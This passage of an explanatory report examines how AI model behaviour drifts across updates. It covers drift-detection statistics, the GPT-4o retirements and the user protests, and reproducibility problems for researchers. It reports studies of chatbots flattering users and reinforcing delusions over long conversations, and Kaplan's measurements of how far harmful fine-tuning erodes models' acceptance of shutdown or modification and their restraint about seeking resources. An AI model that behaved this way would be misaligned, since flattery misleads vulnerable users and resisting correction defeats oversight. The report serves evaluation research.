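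Two more detections involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to V3.1 on 23 January, so these two hosts may have made a similar swap, but this is a guess based on the timing. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) also found large differences in stability, both between providers of nominally the same model and within individual providers. Its monitor also uses only ordinary API output, but it combines evidence from successive checks before reporting a change.

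### What the tests miss

These methods all require sending many controlled requests through an API. An app user can't ask for log probabilities or set the temperature to 0, and the app adds its own instructions, memories and routing. The Claude Code faults of 2026 didn't affect the API, so API monitoring would have missed the worse answers that users of the program were getting. A novelist can repeat saved prompts in the app and compare the answers, but this is closer to Model Equality Testing than to the cheap methods, and collecting ten answers to each of 25 prompts by hand would take hours.

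Even with API access, a test that reads only the first token can miss a change that appears later in the answer. As Chauvin and colleagues point out in the log probability study, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends a text more likely, which would leave the first token the same. They consider such changes rare, but the Perplexity user described this kind of change. The test would probably also miss a stricter filter for violent scenes, since the letter "x" contains nothing to block. A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the monitor's requests and answer them from the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

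Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause either. New weights, a different type of chip and an edited system prompt can all shift the same log probabilities. Any of these changes may matter to a researcher who needs repeatable results, but many won't matter to a novelist. One extra training example can trigger the log probability test without altering anything a reader would notice in a chapter. Finding out whether a change matters to users requires comparing the tone, refusals and values in full answers from before and after it.

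## Measuring how behaviour has changed between versions

A tester can check whether an updated model refuses more requests or flatters people more by sending the same prompts to both versions, or to the same model name on two dates, and applying one scoring rule to the full answers. The rule reduces each answer to an outcome, such as "refused" or "answered", so a change of wording alone doesn't count. The tester also needs a null test, because some outcomes will differ even if the model hasn't changed.

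### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest measure of behavioural drift is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between the two versions:

*D* = (number of prompts with a different outcome) / (number of prompts)

This *D* is different from the *D* in Gao and colleagues' test, which compares the text of the answers. It also differs from the change in the total number of refusals. If ten requests out of 100 switch from "answered" to "refused" and ten others switch the other way, the total stays the same, but *D* is 20% because 20 of the 100 requests changed.

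Suppose a tester sends 200 borderline requests, many of them for violent scenes in novels, to an assistant in March and again in October. The assistant refuses 12 in March (6%) and 30 in October (15%), a rise of 9 percentage points. As a null test, the tester also sends the same requests a second time in March and gets 15 refusals, 1.5 points more than the first time.

The standard error shows how far chance typically moves such a difference. If the tester treats the March and October runs as independent, it is:

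√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points

The rise is three times its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The difference in the null test is smaller than one standard error.

This calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same prompts. Some requests are so extreme that almost any version would refuse them, and many are so mild that none would. Pairing the two answers to each prompt removes this variation:

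| | Refused in October | Answered in October |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in March | 10 | 2 |
| Answered in March | 20 | 168 |

Of the 200 prompts, 22 switched, so *D* is 11%. Only these prompts carry information about the change. The paired standard error is √(22 − 18²/200)/200, or about 2.3 points, which narrows the interval to between 5 and 13 points. If nothing had changed, each of the 22 prompts would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would happen about once in 8,000 tries. Pairing also gives the tester a list of the 20 newly refused requests, which could show a crime novelist, for example, that most of them involve knives.

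*D* can't be negative, so chance always pushes it up. If four prompts switched to a refusal in the null test and one switched the other way, *D* was 2.5% even though the model hadn't changed. The tester should compare the 11% with 2.5%, not zero.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

An early study of this kind attracted wide attention in July 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both snapshots by date in its API, so the study measured the size of a disclosed change. These results come from the revised version of the paper:

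| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that worked after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The code results depend heavily on the scoring rule. The prompts asked for code only, but the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around it, so most of its answers failed when the researchers submitted them unedited to an automatic checker. With the marks removed, more of its programs worked than in March. The update would have broken software that ran the model's code automatically but helped someone who copied the code by hand.

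The sensitive questions were 100 requests that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 became safer on this test because it answered fewer of them. Its average response also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it began refusing with only an apology instead of giving a paragraph of reasons.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 1,506 questions from opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 version twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Random variation between runs therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

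On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Based on these figures, up to 8.2% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed. A user who had learned which kinds of question the model got right would have had to relearn this after the update.

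### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly change by fine-tuning. A model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt.

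They also objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on this test and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the models were equally bad at the task and that only their guesses had changed.

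Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revision, and the results partly support this criticism. The June version did call nearly every number composite, but the March version's 84% accuracy is too high for guessing. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites. This result probably differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because they left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised paper included easy ones such as 16,450, which ends in a zero.

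The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped showing its work. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but the average answer on this task fell from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so much of the drop in score came from the June version ignoring the instruction, which is a change in behaviour. The revised paper's main conclusion was still that behaviour had changed substantially in three months, and it listed weaker instruction-following as a common cause.

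The distinction between a lost ability and one that needs a new prompt matters less to users than to researchers, because someone with seven months of tested prompts loses time in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the ability's continued existence is "little comfort to a frustrated ChatGPT user".

A comparison of only two test dates can also miss a change that later reverses. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months. On a test of recognising emotions in text, the model scored 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. Comparing only June and September would have shown almost no drift.

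### A reversal in long conversations

Most of these tests use one prompt and one answer, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations of 20 turns. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages, most of which concerned conspiracy theories or suggested mania or psychosis. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking.

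Graders checked each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the total per turn.

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025. They compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they based their study on, which came from the same alias and the same 14 openings. The model's harmful score was about ten times its helpful score in August, but by October the helpful score was higher by a similar factor. GPT-5 graded both sets. Two human graders saw a smaller gap in the October conversations, with a helpful score of 5.05 and a harmful score of 1.95.

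GPT-4o's scores through the API were roughly the same in both months, and a general difference between the two teams' procedures would probably have shifted those scores too. But the study had only 14 conversations per condition and did not repeat them on the same date to measure how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. Only the opening message was fixed, so a small difference in an early reply could change what the simulated user said next and grow over later turns. These weaknesses make the exact ratios uncertain but are unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

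The result applies to the API, and the app behaved differently. GPT-4o's harmful score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the ChatGPT app. It also suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, scoring 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the app. Kirgis and colleagues tested the app in only one period, so they could not show whether its users experienced the same reversal.

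Averages over a whole conversation can also hide a change in timing. In the app, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 scored almost the same for suggesting outside help, at 0.81 and 0.85. GPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on. A user who became more distressed over an evening would have received quite different treatment from the two models.

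### Values across model generations

Other researchers have compared the values that models express. According to Kaplan, a 2026 study by M. Z. Naser, *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, tracked how moral values changed across released versions of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) mapped the values of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The GPT models' values became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also shifted models' values, in directions that varied by model.

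*The Moving Target* measured trustworthiness across three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used five benchmarks with three prompt formats, for 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored items. The average difference between neighbouring generations was well above what chance alone would produce. The paper recommends dating every trust score and tying it to one exact version, since a good score for one Qwen model doesn't show that the next would also score well. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, similarly advise organisations that deploy language models to report drift after updates and to retest behaviour they had already checked.

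These comparisons are between separately released models, so some change is expected. They provide little evidence of how much values shift when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. Kaplan also points out that Naser's study and the ChatGPT studies by Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues do not report the smallest change their methods could have detected.

### Kaplan's measuring instrument

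Kaplan set out in October 2026 to test AI models for drift. The test covers three tendencies: whether a model declines resources or influence it doesn't need, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Each of the first two has 30 questions in six wordings. Another AI model judges whether each answer is "aligned", meaning it shows the desired behaviour. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

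In the null test, every version of a model answered each question twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the signed difference between the two sets of answers on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, and its typical size was about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that contained subtly harmful advice. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. The table shows the resulting drift on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

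| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until nine-tenths of the training answers were harmful, but the same weights showed a steady decline when reasoning was off. Even the original Qwen, before this training, gave aligned answers on self-interest 95.6% of the time with reasoning and 82.8% without. A tester therefore has to keep the reasoning setting the same on both dates, which is difficult in an app whose router decides when the model reasons.

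When the judge scored 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge. A judge with a constant bias can still measure change, because the bias affects both versions equally. This requires the judge to stay the same, and commercial models can change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, got opposite results with GPT-4o as the judge in May and June. Saving the answers and having one judge score both versions' answers on the same day avoids this problem.

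Kaplan also reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. The smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times its standard error. In the refusal example, the paired standard error is 2.3 points, so this minimum is about 6 points and the test would often miss a rise of 4. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. Adding reworded versions of the same questions helps less than adding new ones, because a model tends to respond similarly to all versions of a question.

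When the instrument detects no drift, Kaplan gives a range for the possible change instead of reporting "no change". For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the range was 3 points either way. This result is precise but applies only to the setting tested, since the same model had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

A preliminary experiment shows why a single overall score can mislead. Kaplan tested Qwen on seven tendencies before and after harmful training. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for accepting oversight by about 16. If all seven tendencies counted equally, those two falls would lower the average by only about 5 points, and small gains in the other tendencies could offset even that. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two tendencies,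 because a result picked for being large is often partly luck. On the new questions, the score for self-interest fell by 12 points, a smaller but still clear drop.

Kaplan tested two small open models after deliberate fine-tuning, not closed models or providers' updates. Measuring a commercial service may be harder, because Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and an outsider can't choose which server handles a request. A 3-point drift in a commercial API could therefore be unrelated to the model's training.

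### What researchers rarely measure

None of these studies directly measures the qualities that matter most to a novelist in the middle of a book: a model's voice, how it collaborates and how it behaves after months of shared context. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' tests of simple style instructions. Told not to apologise or to say "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. Its accuracy in following some single formatting rules hardly changed between the two versions, but its accuracy on pairs of them fell by as much as 24 points. A novelist who gives the assistant ten style rules would therefore learn little from testing them one at a time.

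Voice is difficult to score because readers disagree about it. Even with written definitions, the two human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about sycophancy (their ratings of each turn had a correlation of 0.21) and hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09). They would probably agree even less about whether a paragraph still sounds like the same narrator. A blind comparison of pages from two versions would also need pairs of pages from the same version, because readers will sometimes see a difference that isn't there.

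Shared context is hard to test. Kirgis and colleagues' conversations ended after 20 turns and used no saved memories, and Kaplan's questions had no project history. A researcher could save a real project's files and conversation, then give both versions the same next request. This would show how each version continues work the old one began, but not how the project would have developed if the novelist had worked with the new version from the start. To test that, two groups of writers would have to work with different versions for months, and both versions would have to stay available and unchanged throughout.

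## Creative and professional projects: the removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025, users found out the same day, and in February 2026 they had 15 days' notice. OpenAI named the model and the date both times, so neither removal was a silent update, but the first left users no time to finish their work with the old model.

### August 2025: removal without warning

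OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its release notes that day listed eight older models that it would remove from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which most people had used by default. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. ChatGPT then reopened existing conversations with the nearest GPT-5 model, so a novelist who returned to a half-written scene would have continued it with GPT-5. Developers kept access to the old models through the API.

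OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to replace a confusing menu of models with software that chose one for each prompt. That software broke for part of launch day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some early complaints may therefore have been caused by the fault rather than the model.

In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that in June customer support had promised in writing that the launch of GPT-5 would not remove any existing model. The report is unconfirmed.

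Within a day of the removal, on 8 August, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. According to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*, the model came back that weekend behind a setting called "show legacy models", then returned to the main menu for all paying users a few days later. Free users did not get it back.

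With the second step, Altman promised that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o. In another post, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work was "a mistake". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that users needed "some level of predictability" about major changes, which OpenAI already gave its enterprise customers.

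### February 2026: removal with 15 days' notice

The #Keep4o Community (2026), which campaigns for the model's return, says that Altman stated on camera in late October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". In November, OpenAI gave about three months' notice of two related retirements, but it did not announce a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 29 January 2026.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Date of removal | Notice |
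|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven other models in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| The chat version of GPT-4o in the API | November 2025 | 16 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |

The API date comes from VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025), which adds that other versions of GPT-4o would stay in the API. Developers who used the chat version through the API had about six times as much notice as ChatGPT subscribers. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers also had longer, since they could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

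In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move "key use cases, like creative ideation" and preferred the model's warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, strengthened their support for creative work and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that retiring old models would let it focus on the ones most people used. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

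In OpenAI's defence, people who relied on GPT-4o had already lost it once and then had six more months to use it. Anyone who heard Altman say in August that its future depended on usage had a reason to prepare. But if the campaign reports the October statement correctly, people who heard it had reason to think they no longer needed to.

The 15 days were also a poor time to test a replacement, because the replacement kept changing. OpenAI had unintentionally reduced the Extended thinking setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January and restored it on 4 February. On 10 February, three days before the retirement, it changed the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant, so a novelist who had compared that model with GPT-4o on 1 February would have had to repeat the comparison. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had presented as an answer to GPT-4o's users, from ChatGPT on 11 March, and removed GPT-5.2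 in June.

### What the 0.1% figure counts

OpenAI also cited low demand as a reason for the retirement, saying that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o "each day". It did not define "users". Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had the model menu, so if OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice.

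A daily figure also undercounts occasional use. A novelist who wrote with GPT-4o only on Sundays would appear in it one day in seven.

The percentage still represents many people. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) estimated about 800,000, based on 800 million weekly users. This estimate applies a daily share to a weekly total, so the number of GPT-4o users on any one day was probably lower, and the number over a week could have been higher. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o had become a small part of its service, but it doesn't measure how many unfinished projects depended on the model.

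### What people protested about

*Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most systematic study of the August 2025 protest. Lai collected all 1,482 public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, written by 381 accounts. Two researchers read and labelled every post.

About 13% of the posts expressed instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built GPT-4o into their work. About 27% expressed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated the model as a friend or companion, and 6% expressed both. By these counts, roughly two-thirds expressed neither. The split is approximate because Lai classifies one-sided emotional bonds as relational in the text but as instrumental dependency in the codebook.

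One creative professional had used GPT-4o as a partner in a business and called its disappearance without notice "a huge blow". Other users found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks. Many objected to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai then tested whether posts about lost choice were more likely to include demands for rights, such as consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions. Software searched the posts for preset phrases and graded how strongly each post described a loss of choice.

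| Language about lost choice | Posts | Demanded rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned lost choice at all were 1.85 times as likely to demand rights as those that did not (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Mentioning lost choice had no clear link with grief. Lai concludes that the way OpenAI made the change helped turn private complaints into collective protest.

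The 51.6% figure is based on 16 of 31 posts, and given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, and several posts by one person are not independent evidence. The data also can't show that losing the choice caused the demands, because people who already thought in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

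The choice of hashtag also limits the study. People who post #keep4o want to keep GPT-4o, so the sample shows how they argued but not how many ChatGPT users agreed. It covers only one platform, one language and nine days, and people often exaggerate in public posts. It would also miss a screenwriter who cancelled a subscription or got used to GPT-5 without posting about it.

The campaign's own evidence has the same problem to a greater degree. The #Keep4o Community reports a survey of 645 people in which every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs. A unanimous result is likely when a survey mostly reaches people who miss the old model, and users content with GPT-5.2 had little reason to answer this one. The survey helps show what committed users thought the newer models lacked, but its percentages should not be generalized to other users.

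The campaign also analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, using a language model to help label them. Of those with a clear theme, 44% were about OpenAI's power over its models and their retirement, and 38% were about the model's value and behaviour. This fits Lai's finding that control mattered to protesters, although the campaign designed its own categories.

### Why skill with one model loses value

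Users in Lai's study described learning GPT-4o's quirks, refining their prompts and building working methods around its output. One Reddit user complained, in a post title listed in *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users*, that the GPT-5 upgrade had "wrecked months of my work". The user probably still had the files from those months, but the effort spent learning to work with GPT-4o had lost much of its value.

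Prompts lose value when a model is replaced because many correct faults the next model may not share. In *GPT 4o deprecated on ChatGPT App*, a Plus subscriber complained that GPT-5 followed multi-step prompts less faithfully and gave less control over tone. The post contains no test, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was worse at these tasks or needed different prompts.

A model change can also disrupt a user's routine. A novelist might ask for six openings to each chapter and combine the best two. This no longer works if the new model's six openings are nearly alike, even if each is better written than before.

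OpenAI could not easily have given a newer model GPT-4o's habits. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026) cites an OpenAI developer who explained that random factors change a model's personality with every training run. The company can keep running the old weights or train a similar model.

The third loss is knowledge of when to trust the assistant. After seven months, a novelist may have learned to accept its checks of the timeline but verify its medical details. If the new model is better at medicine and worse at timelines, the novelist will still be verifying the medical details when the timeline needs it more.

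### How a more accurate update can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this last kind of loss before ChatGPT existed. In its example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for those patients.

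The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which paid volunteers worked with a simulated AI called Marvin to decide whether objects were defective. For each of 150 objects, a player could accept Marvin's answer or get the right answer from a tool. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the tool earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

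After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on objects it had already been getting wrong. Others got an incompatible update, in which Marvin started making mistakes on objects it used to get right. For a third group, Marvin's pattern of mistakes stayed the same.

A hypothetical case with 100 objects shows how large the effect could be. The player has learned to accept Marvin's answer on 80 objects and use the tool for the other 20, and keeps doing so after the update.

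| Version of Marvin | Correct answers | Mistakes among the 80 trusted objects | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 85 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, worst case | 85 | 15 | $0.20 |

A newcomer who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted all 100 answers after either update would earn $1.00, which is more than the experienced player would earn in the worst case.

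In the experiment, teams with the incompatible update did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin, while teams with a compatible update did better. Players with the incompatible version recovered as they learned its new pattern of mistakes, but they made wrong decisions while learning it.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as a score, *C*:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

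The score is 1 if the update adds no new mistakes. In the worst case above it is 65/80, or about 0.81. The researchers then trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Ordinary retraining improved overall performance in every case but introduced many new mistakes, with scores ranging from only 0.40 to 0.76.

Developers can reduce them by changing what training rewards. The researchers added a second penalty to the usual one:

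*L*꜀ = *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the ordinary penalty for mistakes, *D* is an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. At first this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

Later work tried to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by training updates for individual users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) gave more weight to avoiding new mistakes that a particular user was likely to encounter. In one set of results, choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely, with a standard deviation or similar measure of spread of 17 points. Several methods made things worse for some users.

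Chen and colleagues' medical exam results for GPT-3.5 showed that a steady overall score can hide many changed answers in large language models too. But Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule, and players learned immediately whether each answer was right. A novelist may wait months for an editor to say that the assistant's advice about a chapter was bad, so relearning when to trust the assistant could take much longer. Fiction also has no answer key, so *C* is hard to compute for a writing assistant.

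### The case for the newer models

In *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a short study of discussions on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, Lin (2025) observed that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Its supporters on Reddit often cited coding. Lin gives no counts, so the balance of opinion is unknown.

OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to flatter users less and invent fewer facts. A novelist who wants an honest reader should welcome both changes. People may have called GPT-5 cold partly because it lacked the excessive agreement that OpenAI had been trying to remove since the April 2025 update. Altman admitted in a post that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

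Usage figures don't show which model was better for creative work, because most people had GPT-5.2 by default and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Side-by-side examples are weak evidence too. Lin describes users who posted screenshots in which GPT-4o gave the better answer, but they knew which model wrote each answer and chose which pairs to post. A blind comparison on a fixed set of prompts would avoid both problems. Even then, a reader who prefers GPT-5's page on its own might prefer GPT-4o's as the next page of a book that GPT-4o helped write.

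### GPT-4.5 and the canvas editor

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT, and 90 days' notice for its reasoning model o3. It said both had limited usage. Only paying users could still select them. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* noted that OpenAI had announced GPT-4.5's retirement quietly, in the release notes. A subscriber who didn't read those notes or the technology press could easily have missed it.

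The same update removed canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reported that blocks inside the chat would take over its functions. OpenAI gave no advance notice, but paying users could keep using canvas with older models for a while. A novelist who revised chapters in canvas therefore had to choose between the newest model and a familiar editor.

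Thirty days is twice the notice that GPT-4o's users received. It may be enough time to save a set of test prompts or finish a short story, but hardly enough to finish a novel. Large organisations again had more time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets them turn on selected older models for a limited period so that staff can adapt or "wrap up ongoing projects".

### The dispute over ChatGPT's voices

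A change of voice can disrupt a project even when the written assistant stays the same. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) describes three voice modes that ChatGPT has had. Standard mode turns speech into text, has a language model answer and then reads the answer aloud, which causes a delay. Advanced mode processes sound directly but waits for the speaker to finish. Live, which runs on GPT-Live, a model OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and talk at the same time and add short remarks.

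OpenAI first planned to retire Standard on 9 September 2025, but abandoned the plan the next day after protests. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would retire both Standard and Advanced on 11 December, which gave users 31 days' notice. Old voice conversations will remain, but users who continue them will be talking to GPT-Live.

OpenAI's case for retiring ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard voice resembles the one it made about GPT-4o. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live arrived and that nearly everyone who talked to ChatGPT now used GPT-Live. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* called the objectors a small but vocal section of users.

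A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep Standard alongside Live and preserve the character of its nine original voices. It cites professional, educational and accessibility uses. Like the GPT-4o survey, it can show that such uses exist but not how common they are. A plausible example is a novelist who listens to each chapter in the same steady voice to catch clumsy sentences and may not want an assistant that can interject.

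*ChatGPTの旧音声2種とカスタムGPT、12月11日に終了 音声は新モデルへ自動で切り替え* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that custom GPTs will also end on 11 December, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* indicate that retirement dates can differ for organisations. A writer who uses a custom GPT as an editor and talks to it through Advanced voice may have to replace both at once.

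## Research projects whose results stop repeating

A model change that only slows a novelist down can make part of a study unusable, because researchers often need to compare results from different dates. Researchers use language models as instruments to label texts, judge other models' answers or stand in for people in a survey. They also work with them as collaborators for months, getting help with reading, coding and writing. One project can do both. Facchini measured bias in models from five providers, and also used Claude to search the literature, write analysis scripts and draft much of the paper.

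### How a change damages each role

If a model used for measurement changes during a study, the results can show a trend that isn't there. Suppose a political scientist has a model label 1,000 posts a month, and 20% of them are hostile every month. The model catches all of those but also flags 5% of the harmless posts, so it reports 24%. If an update in July makes it flag 10% of the harmless posts, it reports 28%, and hostility seems to have grown. A model used to simulate survey respondents may even stop answering, as GPT-4 largely did between the two rounds of opinion-poll questions that Chen and colleagues gave it in 2023.

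A change of model does less harm to finished work than to work that depends on judgements nobody wrote down. An analysis script that Claude wrote in March will still give the same result on the same data in October. But an assistant that treated sarcasm as criticism in the first 40 interviews may treat it as humour in the next 40, and the two halves would then no longer be comparable. Facchini used a language model to help classify 43 passages from providers' documents, but did so in a single round and published each classification with its source, so readers can check the work without the model.

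### The same experiment in May and June 2026

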